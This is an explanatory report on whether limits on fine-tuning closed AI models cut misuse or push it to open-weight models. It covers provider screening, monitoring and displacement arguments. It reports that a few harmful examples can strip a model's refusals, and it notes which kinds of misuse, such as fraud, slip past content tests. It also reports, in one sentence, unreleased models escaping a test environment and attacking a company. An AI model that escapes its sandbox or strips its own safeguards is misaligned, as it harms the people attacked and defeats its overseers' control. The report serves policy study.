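# Do restrictions on fine-tuning closed AI models reduce misuse or move it to open-weight models?

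## Fine-tuning, open weights and the question of displacement

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of examples. Businesses use it to make a general-purpose language model write in a house style, follow the conventions of a specialised field, or do one narrow task cheaply and well. The same procedure can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests or make it better at harmful tasks. A company that wants to prevent this can limit who may fine-tune its models and on what data.

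Fine-tuning restrictions apply only to closed models, whose weights stay with the developer and which everyone else uses through an online service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so a person whom a closed provider turns away can fine-tune one of those instead. Restrictions on closed models might therefore reduce misuse, or they might only move it to open-weight models.

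### What a small training run changes

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that it uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. What the model can do and what it refuses to do both depend on them. To fine-tune a model, a customer supplies prompts paired with the answers they want. The training program compares the model's predictions with those answers, moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeats. Google Cloud describes its own service as adjusting the weights to minimise the difference between the model's predictions and the labels in the customer's data.

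Fine-tuning takes little data. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, a job requires at least 10 examples, improvements appear with 50 to 100 examples, and training takes minutes or hours. The guide's example job processed 1,700 tokens (fragments of words) and finished in about 15 minutes. At the launch price of $25 per million training tokens given in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), a job of that size would have cost about four cents.

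A few dozen examples can have such a large effect because the model has already learned many facts and skills from training on a large part of the internet. The examples mostly teach it which of these to use and how. Larger sets of examples can also make a model more capable. The software company Cosine trained GPT-4o on examples of engineers at work and, in August 2024, reached a then-record 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

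Late in a model's development, developers train it to refuse certain questions, using far less data than they used to teach it chemistry or programming. This training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model learned. Fine-tuning on examples in which the model answers those questions pushes the weights back toward answering them.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, identify two ways a customer's modifications can raise risk: by improving the model's capabilities or by undoing its developer's safety features. In their example of the second, a developer trains a model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a customer's further training overrides that refusal. A customer can raise risk without meaning any harm, because a legitimate improvement in the model's skills may also serve a harmful purpose.

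### Someone else's service, or one's own copy

A fine-tuning service keeps the whole process on the provider's side. The customer uploads a file of examples, picks a base model and waits. What comes back is a name, beginning with "ft:" in OpenAI's case, by which the customer can call the new model over the internet. The customer never receives the weights. The provider can look at the training file, test the resulting model, watch what people do with it and close the account. OpenAI said in 2024 that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored their use. (How much such checks catch is a separate question.)

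How much the developer can see depends on the arrangement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud rather than directly, and in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* it promised customers that their training data would stay in their own Amazon environment. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic has no access to what customers send and receive on such cloud platforms, except with models it designates as "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review. A closed model can even run in the customer's own building. In *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2 December 2026), Amazon offers Claude on hardware it installs and operates inside customers' data centres. The model is still closed because Amazon runs the machines, and customers can use Claude but don't get a copy of its weights to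 use freely.

With an open-weight model, the customer does have that copy. They need no account and no approval for their training data, and the developer cannot take the file back. They still need hardware and expertise, but less of each than before. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a subset of a model's parameters, costs less and needs less data than training all of them, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, though full training can give better results.

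People without the hardware can rent it. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a service for training open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into "custom models you own" on infrastructure the company runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says that such training used to require hiring an infrastructure team, finding processors and debugging failed runs, and that the lab's Tinker service reduces it to a few lines of code. Both companies are describing their own products, so they may exaggerate. A company that rents out training could also screen its customers, but a customer who dislikes the screening can take the same open model to another provider or train it on their own machine. Customers who want to fine-tune Claude or GPT can only go through the developer or its cloud partners.

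### Withholding, screening and withdrawing

Providers of closed models restrict fine-tuning in three ways. They can offer it only on older or smaller models, which limits the ability of any model a customer can retrain. They can screen customers, training data, fine-tuned models or later use to try to stop harmful customers while letting lawful ones through. Or they can withdraw a fine-tuning service they used to offer, which stops both harmful and lawful customers from using it.

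When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the three leading American developers in late 2025, two of them already withheld fine-tuning of their flagship models. OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5, but customers could fine-tune only the older GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Anthropic's was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but customers could fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. Google allowed customers to fine-tune its best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

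A year later, there is less on offer, because Anthropic's one tunable model, Claude 3 Haiku, is gone. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) had presented Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, as the only fully managed way to fine-tune Claude. At the end of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed no other Claude model, and listed this one in a single region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku became a "Legacy" model on Bedrock on 10 March 2026, a status that rules out new fine-tuning jobs, and shut down on 10 September. Unless Amazon has added a newer Claude model since July, no customer can start fine-tuning one on Bedrock today. Under its terms, Anthropic still "may offer" such services.

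Google still offers fine-tuning, but it is less clear whether this extends to its most capable models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives instructions. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, lists the models supported in June as Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 series. (The "Pro" in the headline is 2.5 Pro.) However, one customer saw only the 2.5 models in the menu and asked Google for permission to tune 3.1 Flash-Lite, in a forum post headed *Allowlist request*. Another, in *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, was planning for that model's shutdown on 17 October 2026 and asked whether Google would open any 3.x model to replace it. The June list also predates Gemini 4 Neon, which Google made generally available on 18 November, according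 to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

### How OpenAI closed its service

OpenAI's withdrawal is the clearest and best documented of the three cases. OpenAI notified developers on 7 May 2026, and the first stage took effect the same day. In April, the company had already scheduled several fine-tuned models for shutdown in October, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

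| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini stop working |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining active customers can no longer start new training jobs |
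| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with all fine-tuned versions of them |

In May, OpenAI promised that fine-tuned models would keep running until it retired their base models. In October, it set the retirement of the GPT-4.1 models for 14 January, so a customer who fine-tunes one on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement and says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity beyond a shutdown date.

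OpenAI explained why it is ending self-serve fine-tuning in an email to developers, but not in its timetable, its developer guide or the update it added to the 2024 launch announcement. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), a post on the blog of Tessl, a company selling tools for coding agents, quotes from the email. OpenAI wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats better and that prompting them is "cheaper and faster", so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passage does not mention misuse. On OpenAI's forum, one developer suspected a shortage of computing power (*OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*), and another thought the decision might be a way to save money (*OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*).

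OpenAI may have had an unstated safety motive for the closure, but the timetable makes that less likely. It let active customers continue training for another eight months, although its general policy on retiring models allows faster timetables for "safety or compliance concerns". On the public evidence, the withdrawal restricts access but was not a safety measure. It shuts out hospitals as well as fraudsters, and any misuse it prevents is a side effect.

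Some organisations could still fine-tune the same OpenAI models through Microsoft, which resells them on its Foundry platform. Microsoft kept fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini open to customers who had signed up by 31 March 2026. It said GPT-4o training would end no earlier than the end of September, and it promised to host the fine-tuned models until 31 March 2027.

### Displacement, substitution, rebound and offset

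Suppose a school canteen stops selling fizzy drinks. Pupils had been drinking 100 cans a day. In the first week they drink 20, since only a few think of bringing their own. By the end of term the figure is back up to 80: word has got round that the corner shop is open before lessons, and some pupils have moved on to bottled iced tea, which has as much sugar and which the canteen still sells. (Count a bottle as a can.)

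Going to the shop, or buying the iced tea, is substitution: replacing a restricted input with another that serves the same purpose. The sugar that pupils go on drinking as a result, in another place or another form, is displacement. The climb from 20 back towards 100 is the rebound. Offset puts a number on it, as the share of the restriction's first effect that substitution cancels:

offset = (80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.75

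An offset of 0 would mean that the whole initial drop lasted, and an offset of 1 that none of it did. Here the ban has cut consumption by 20 cans a day, a quarter of the apparent drop in the first week. A head teacher who saw only that the canteen sold no fizzy drinks might report a complete success.

AI providers can count the training files they reject and the accounts they close, but they can't count what rejected customers do next. If someone is refused a model for writing fraudulent emails and trains an open-weight model to write them instead, that is substitution, and the resulting fraud is displaced misuse. Substitution alone is not evidence of harm, because building a legitimate tool on open weights, such as a law firm's drafting assistant, displaces no misuse. TMTPost's *OpenAI的“亲儿子”，想要用中国开源模型拿回自主权* reports that the American legal-technology company Harvey announced its first model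 of its own in August 2026, trained on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.

How much misuse moves to open-weight models depends partly on how good those models are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best of them only about four months behind the closed ones. It also depends on how many of the people refused have the skill and patience to switch. Neither factor can be measured from a provider's records.

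Controls on drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, are a similar kind of restriction with a longer record. Like fine-tuning access, these chemicals have many lawful buyers and a few harmful ones, and a drug producer who loses one source can look for another supplier, chemical or recipe. Researchers have studied drug supply before and after governments tightened the rules, which makes it possible to check whether supply fell at first, whether it recovered and whether producers switched to substitutes.

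## Three views of what restrictions achieve

People who build, sell and study AI models disagree about whether restrictions on closed models reduce misuse. Some think the misuse mostly moves elsewhere. Others think restrictions reduce harm even though some people get around them. A third group thinks that judging a restriction requires considering any limits on open-weight substitutes and what lawful users lose.

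Few of these people write specifically about fine-tuning services. They mostly argue about the refusals that developers train into closed models, export controls, or whether companies should publish weights at all. Their reasoning also applies to fine-tuning, though not always perfectly.

### Misuse mostly moves

This view starts from marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to open-weight models by comparing them with closed models and with older tools such as web search. An open model that describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same description.

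Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for anyone who claims that open models increase a particular kind of misuse. The analyst should say who would do the harm and how, estimate how much of it already happens, list the existing defences, show what harm open models add, consider how easily new defences could counter that added harm, and state their assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps, they found six incomplete.

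The same test works in the other direction, by asking how much misuse would end if a closed provider shut its fine-tuning service but people could still use open-weight models. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on publishing AI research, uses the term "counterfactual possession" for what attackers and defenders would have obtained anyway. If the people a provider turns away would have obtained an equivalent model anyway, turning them away changes little.

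In one of their two examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long used other tools for this. Their method of comparing open models with existing tools has held up better than this finding, which dates from February 2024, before AI agents were breaking into companies on their own.

Their other example was sexualised images of real people made without consent, where they judged the marginal risk considerable. People fine-tune open image models on photographs of a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, others can use it with little skill on a laptop or a phone. A closed image service could refuse all such training with little effect on the problem, because the people making these images already have a substitute that suits them better.

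Defenders of open models also argue that restrictions mainly affect legitimate users. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), predicted that a US ban on open weights would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, makes a similar point about refusals. An AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. As Forlini reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), the company's security team first tried to investigate with a closed American model. The logs contained live attack code, according to The Next Web, and the model's safeguards blocked the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines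 to analyse more than 17,000 log entries.

Delangue argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. "Attackers are already using agents, and they obviously don't respect any guardrails," he told Forlini. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, concluded more broadly from the incident that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle".

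The incident is weaker evidence for displacement than it seems, because nobody in it misused an open model after being refused a closed one. The attackers were OpenAI's own unreleased models, which had escaped from a test environment, The Stack reports. The only user refused was the victim, Hugging Face, whose staff switched to an open model during the emergency. They switched quickly, but the company's business is hosting open models, and most people would take longer.

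Most people may not need to do any training, however. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" open models, whose safeguards have already been removed. Some open models have few safeguards to begin with. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Someone who wants to fine-tune a closed model only to stop it refusing can download one of these instead.

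The provider also can no longer monitor a person who switches to an open-weight model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August, opposes a ban on open weights but acknowledges that they carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace. The letter doesn't discuss closed fine-tuning services, but if it is right about tracing, pushing a fraudster from a monitored service to a private copy makes the misuse harder to track.

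Put together, the argument runs:

1. A refused person can get an open-weight model that serves the harmful purpose about as well.
2. The people most intent on harm are the first to switch, and they cause most of the harm. (Disputed)
3. Once they have switched, the provider can't watch them or close their accounts.
4. Therefore a restriction mostly moves misuse, and makes it harder to see.

The disputed premise is that determined people switch to open-weight models first and that they cause most of the harm. Its defenders usually argue only for the first claim, which is plausible. Whether the second is true depends on the kind of misuse, and people who favour restrictions think casual misusers cause a good deal of the harm. Others object to the argument's assumption that an open-weight substitute will remain freely available.

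### Restrictions reduce harm even when they leak

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued for keeping models behind a service, at a time when GPT-3 was the leading example. Structured access lets people use a model without receiving what they would need to alter or rebuild it. It requires use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification controls, which stop people from removing the use controls, for example by retraining the model.

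A fine-tuning service is hard to fit into this scheme because it sells retraining. Shevlane suggested that the developer could make the customer's changes "at arm's length", after vetting them on safety and ethical grounds. The developer could also change the rules later or withdraw an ability that turned out to be harmful.

Supporters of restrictions claim only that they stop some people. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, accepts that people can get past the safeguards on closed models, but compares having them to keeping a pistol in a locked cabinet instead of out on a table. Artzi is an academic researcher whose own work depends on open models, so the argument is not self-serving. These safeguards deter people who act on impulse or who would give up at the first technical obstacle.

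Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, also argue that restricting access is worthwhile even if some people could train their own programs, since "reducing the number of actors capable of causing harm is still desirable". Their example is a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxic molecules. In 2021, two researchers set it to reward them instead. Within a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would put such programs behind a service that blocks the most toxic outputs.

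This example challenges their view. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, so the substitute was free. The restriction would help only if few malicious people had the skill to build one. That may well be true for toxins, where a would-be poisoner also has to make the toxin. This is less clear for fraudulent emails, and Anderljung and Hazell themselves expect that sufficiently motivated criminals could fine-tune a model to write them.

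Shevlane raises the possibility that more determined users are also more responsible. Researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that makes it produce text, because they worried about offensive replies. Users could find replacement code online. Shevlane suggests, without data, that those who bothered to look were perhaps more responsible, on average, than those who didn't, but also considers withholding the code a very imprecise way to control a model. If the pattern holds more widely, the people who get past a restriction are not mainly the dangerous ones.

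The argument about delay holds even if misusers are diligent and skilled. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. They argue that as costs fall, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, so abilities spread. But the biggest spenders also get more for their money, so they stay ahead and tend to discover dangerous abilities first. How well society copes then depends on how long malicious people take to acquire a harmful ability after a leading company discovers it.

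The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies this reasoning to hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between closed and open models at four to seven months and calls it "a window for cyber defenders". Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before comparable models become available without the closed models' safeguards.

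A window of a few months is useful only if defenders can act within it, as they sometimes can in software. On biology, Anthropic argued in late July 2026 that capable models might let someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while building a defence takes years even in the best case. Pilz and colleagues also single out biotechnology as a field that may greatly favour attackers. Some defenders are slow in any field. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web. Papadatos was disputing Delangue's claim that open models favour defenders, but if he is right, a hospital would also gain less from a few months' notice.

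Restricting fine-tuning of a closed model delays misuse only while that model is ahead of the open ones. When OpenAI withheld fine-tuning of GPT-5 in late 2025, it kept customers from retraining a model near the front of the field. But open-weight models had almost certainly overtaken GPT-4.1 by the middle of 2026. From then on, screening the people who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 could reduce misuse only by deterring those who wouldn't go to the trouble of switching to an open-weight model.

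So there are really two arguments here, and either could succeed without the other.

The argument from effort:

1. Many people who would misuse a fine-tuned closed model lack the skill or patience to use an open one instead. (Disputed)
2. A restriction stops at least some of these people.
3. Therefore it reduces misuse for as long as switching remains a nuisance.

The argument from delay:

1. For some months, a leading closed model can do harmful things that no open-weight model can.
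2. Defenders use those months to protect what the model could attack. (Disputed)
3. Therefore a restriction reduces harm even if everyone can switch in the end.

People who think misuse mostly moves to open-weight models reject the premise about skill and patience, and their best evidence is the thousands of ready-made uncensored models. That evidence is good for cases where someone just wants a model that doesn't refuse, but weaker where they want one trained on their own material, such as a gang's past conversations with its victims, because they still have to collect the examples and run the training.

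### One channel cannot be judged alone

Anderljung and Hazell also belong here, because they don't think that reducing the number of capable misusers is enough to justify a restriction. Nearly everything that hinders misuse also hinders some good use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They support restricting an ability when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high and the restriction can separate misuse from good use. By these standards, a filter on nerve agents looks promising. A filter on spear phishing (emails written to trick one particular person) looks much worse, because a provider can hardly tell such emails from marketing.

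Lawful users can lose a great deal from restrictions. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationalities in real time, so it switched both off for everyone, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise urges governments to drop costly export controls that miss their aims, and argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act.

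This position also holds that people can turn to open-weight models instead. In Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues report that ten harmful training examples were enough to make both GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and Llama-2-Chat, an open one, answer most harmful requests. Retraining the closed model cost them less than 20 cents. They concluded that a fine-tuning service brings a closed model's risks close to an open model's, and that policymakers should concentrate on how people use models rather than on whether the weights are public. These findings could support closing the fine-tuning service, though doing so would leave Llama-2-Chat as easy to retrain as before.

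MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the US government to review both open and closed models and ban those that fail. MacCarthy answers the objection that criminals would download a banned model anyway by arguing that they would need a site to download it from and, often, a cloud company to run it on. US law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. MacCarthy argues that a ban would push dangerous models into the underground markets that sell stolen credit cards, where ordinary users would not go.

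MacCarthy also compares such a ban to gun control, which has saved lives although some criminals keep their guns. The comparison is limited because, unlike a gun, a model file can be copied a thousand times at almost no cost. MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies beyond the reach of US law are a real obstacle, and proposes cooperation with China.

Anthropic, whose models customers can no longer readily fine-tune, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Instead it wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says these would have to be global to work. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit from rules that burden open ones, just as Delangue's company benefits when customers prefer open ones.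 Still, the demand for equal treatment has some support from Nvidia, which campaigned for open models. Nvidia said that risks of misuse "must be managed wherever advanced AI is deployed", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

Testing open-weight models before release is one way to limit their misuse. The nonprofit Partnership on AI looked for others at a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. Its *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* uses sexual images made without consent as an example. Developers can screen their training data, people who adapt models can add filters, hosting sites can take down models made to produce such images, and app developers can build in detection and reporting. Social media companies can then limit the spread of images that get through. Someone refused by a closed service would face several of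 these checks when switching to an open model, but a person who already has the weights and works alone would avoid most of them.

Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention focus more on prohibited chemicals and their precursors than on knowledge of how to make them. Like controls on drug precursors, these controls achieve little if people can use an uncontrolled chemical instead.

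The argument in steps:

1. The harm a person can do depends on everything they can get hold of, not on what one company sells them.
2. Governments and companies can restrict open-weight models somewhere, whether at release, on hosting sites or on rented hardware. (Disputed)
3. What lawful users lose counts against a restriction.
4. Therefore the same limit on fine-tuning can be worthwhile in one setting and pointless in another.

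An essay in Just Security rejects the disputed premise, at least for export controls on open models, which it predicts will be "porous and ineffective". If that is true of every kind of control on open models, the only justification for fine-tuning restrictions would be the effort and delay they add. Supporters of structured access could accept that. They see no reason for a closed provider to wait for a solution to open weights before turning away poisoners.

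### Where the three views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. **What does screening stop?** Shevlane's proposal needs a developer who can tell harmful modifications from harmless ones. But attackers and defenders both search for software flaws, and the request may look the same from either, as Kapoor and colleagues note. Training data can mislead too. Stanford HAI reports that examples which moderation tools did not flag could also break down a model's refusals. If screening catches hardly anyone, it has little misuse to displace.

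2. **How good is the substitute?** AISI measured the gap for hacking and warns against applying its result to other abilities. The answer also depends on the job. An old model can write a convincing fraudulent email, so a fraudster loses little by switching. Someone hunting for unknown flaws in well-defended software could lose much more.

3. **Who switches?** Delangue has in mind attackers who ignore every rule, and Artzi has in mind people whom a locked cabinet would put off. Both sorts of people exist. What matters is how many there are of each, and neither Delangue nor Artzi offers a count.

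4. **Can anyone restrict the substitute?** Much depends on China, where several of the best open-weight models come from. In July 2026 its leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness and for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not settled how to balance them. In the United States, a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights but kept the option for later, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. Neither government can recall the copies people already have.

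5. **How should one count the harm?** Suppose a restriction puts off 95 petty fraudsters, while five skilled attackers move to an open model. Counting people, misuse has fallen by 95%. Counting damage, it may hardly have fallen, and it may have risen if the provider would have caught the five. Neither count includes the security team that could not read its own logs. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh the benefits of an open model against its risks, and a restriction on a closed one needs the same weighing.

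## How fine-tuning services are screened and what screening can stop

Suppose a small company runs an online forum for teenagers and wants a model that sorts comments into harmless, insulting and threatening. Its moderators have labelled 3,000 comments, many of them vile. To fine-tune a closed model on them, the company may have to pass checks on its identity, its training file, the trained model and how it uses the model. If it fails the last check, it can lose its account.

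This job is lawful but looks alarming, while a fraudster's file of friendly chats with past victims might look harmless. Many screening errors come from this mismatch between how the data looks and what it will be used for.

### Who is asking

The company can't start at OpenAI, which closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026. Of the three leading American developers, only Google clearly still accepts new fine-tuning customers. According to Google Cloud's release notes, fine-tuning became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. The notes on the newer Gemini 4 models don't mention fine-tuning.

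When it checks an organisation's identity, for example, OpenAI may ask for a registered address, a tax or registration number, official documents and a description of what the organisation plans to do, and may compare the answers with official records. The applicant also needs an original government ID from a supported country and sometimes has to take a selfie. OpenAI can approve the application, decline it or ask for more information.

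When OpenAI introduced the ID check in April 2025, it said the aim was to reduce unsafe use, as Singh reported in Business Standard. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check covered at least some fine-tuning: in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is RFT actually available to the public?*, a user gave reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini as an example of what it blocked. (Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model by scoring its answers instead of supplying correct ones.)

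OpenAI learns from this screening who the customer is and what they say they want. That helps against people who need to stay anonymous, or who return under another name after losing an account. It does little against a registered business with a clean record and bad intentions. The screening also puts off lawful customers, such as a student with no organisation or someone whose country isn't on the list. The same forum thread includes a complaint about having to send a selfie video to an outside company.

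A provider can also approve customers by purpose. Google offers cybersecurity versions of Gemini 4 only to customers it has approved for defensive work, according to Google Cloud. A security firm with a good reason to want fewer refusals can apply for one of these versions and may not need to fine-tune.

### The training file

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automated check of a customer's training file for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm before training starts. If the check finds such material above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and is not charged. Customers cannot adjust the thresholds.

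The forum company's file could well fail this check because it is full of the threats and insults that the model has to learn to recognise. Microsoft's sample message tells the customer to "fix the data and try again", but removing the threats would remove examples the model needs. The company's goal is a normal one. When Anthropic launched fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku in 2024, it demonstrated the service by training a moderator for internet forums to spot insults, threats and explicit content.

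Data review is best at catching crude misuse, where the customer uploads openly hateful or violent text. It misses jobs where the text is harmless but the customer uses the model to do harm. It can also miss unintended damage, as a 2023 experiment showed.

Stanford HAI's January 2024 brief describes an experiment in which ten harmful examples could undo two models' refusals. The retrained models also helped with bombs and malware, although the researchers had not trained them on those tasks. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed a general restraint on what the models could already do, rather than teaching them new behaviour. When they trained the same models on popular, harmless datasets, refusals also weakened, though by less. The brief gives the hypothetical example of a company that adapts a model for a school app and removes its safeguards without noticing.

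Research has found that reviewing fine-tuning data is not enough on its own. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists other current defences, including testing the fine-tuned model and moderating its use.

In a forum post titled *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, a developer fine-tuning a model for a lawful purpose reported first running every training prompt through OpenAI's moderation tool. The model still occasionally produced discriminatory or violent replies. The developer filtered these out before users saw them, but worried that they were putting the account at risk.

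### The trained model

The 2023 figures describe services that have since changed. OpenAI and Microsoft now test a fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. Anthropic said in 2024 that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's "low risk of harmful outputs", but its announcement gave no measurements. Stanford's researchers had suggested that closed models might eventually be easier to protect than open ones, with some loss of privacy because the provider would have to inspect all customers' data automatically. Microsoft has tried to limit that loss by running its tests in a private workspace and keeping only a record of whether the model passed.

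OpenAI tests each new model in 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own threshold for failed answers. If the model exceeds any threshold, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model, checks the replies for the same four kinds of harm as in its data check, and blocks the model if harmful replies exceed an acceptable rate.

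These tests are well suited to detecting the damage that the 2023 experiment found. If training has weakened a model's refusals generally, the weakness should appear even on test questions unrelated to the customer's file. The tests work whether or not the customer intended the damage, so the school app's maker would get a warning too.

The tests are much worse suited to fraud. None of Microsoft's four categories covers it. OpenAI's list includes advice on illegal acts, with shoplifting as the example, but a fraudster doesn't need advice. A model that writes warm, plausible messages to lonely people may produce nothing violent, hateful or instructional, in which case a content test would find nothing wrong. Both companies also use thresholds, so a model passes if its failures are rare enough.

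Lawful jobs can also fail screening. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a model for planning data analysis had failed OpenAI's tests. The developer then retrained using an older dataset and the same settings that had previously produced a passing model, but the new model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a repeat, and advised waiting a day or two before resubmitting rejected jobs. This is only one customer's account, but it suggests that the job failed because the tests had changed.

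Google's equivalent is harder to judge. The Google Cloud guide to fine-tuning describes an optional evaluation after training, but its example measures fluency, not safety. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Google had "safety mitigations" for fine-tuning but did not describe them.

### The model in use

Once the forum company has its model, the provider can monitor the model's inputs and outputs. Google Cloud runs automated classifiers over customers' traffic. If these detect something suspicious, Google may log the prompts, keep them for up to 90 days and have an employee review them. However, customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than accepting the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default.

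For the few models it designates "Frontier Models", Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days even if nothing looks suspicious. The Gemini 3 models that customers can fine-tune don't appear to be among them, so fine-tuned models are apparently subject to Google's less strict rules.

OpenAI concentrates its extra checks on biology and hacking. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a response may pause while software checks it, and that seeing a notice about the check doesn't mean the user has broken a rule. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, it may check every request from an account that has recently sent many risky-looking ones. Customers can't fine-tune those models, so this is better evidence of how OpenAI guards its newer models than of how it guards fine-tuned ones.

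Monitoring is the check closest to the misuse itself. Someone who sends the same fraudulent pitch to 10,000 people leaves a pattern that no training file would show, but a single dangerous question leaves much less of a pattern. Monitoring also runs into the same problem as with the forum company's file, because every threat that a teenager posts reaches the provider as a prompt.

Biologists have complained about false alarms too. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a forum thread about OpenAI's safeguards, a diabetes researcher said that the Astra model paused on every turn and occasionally blocked harmless requests. The researcher added that small university labs often cannot get the enterprise access that might help. People whose work goes smoothly rarely post about it, so the thread cannot be used to estimate how common these problems are.

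### Closing the account

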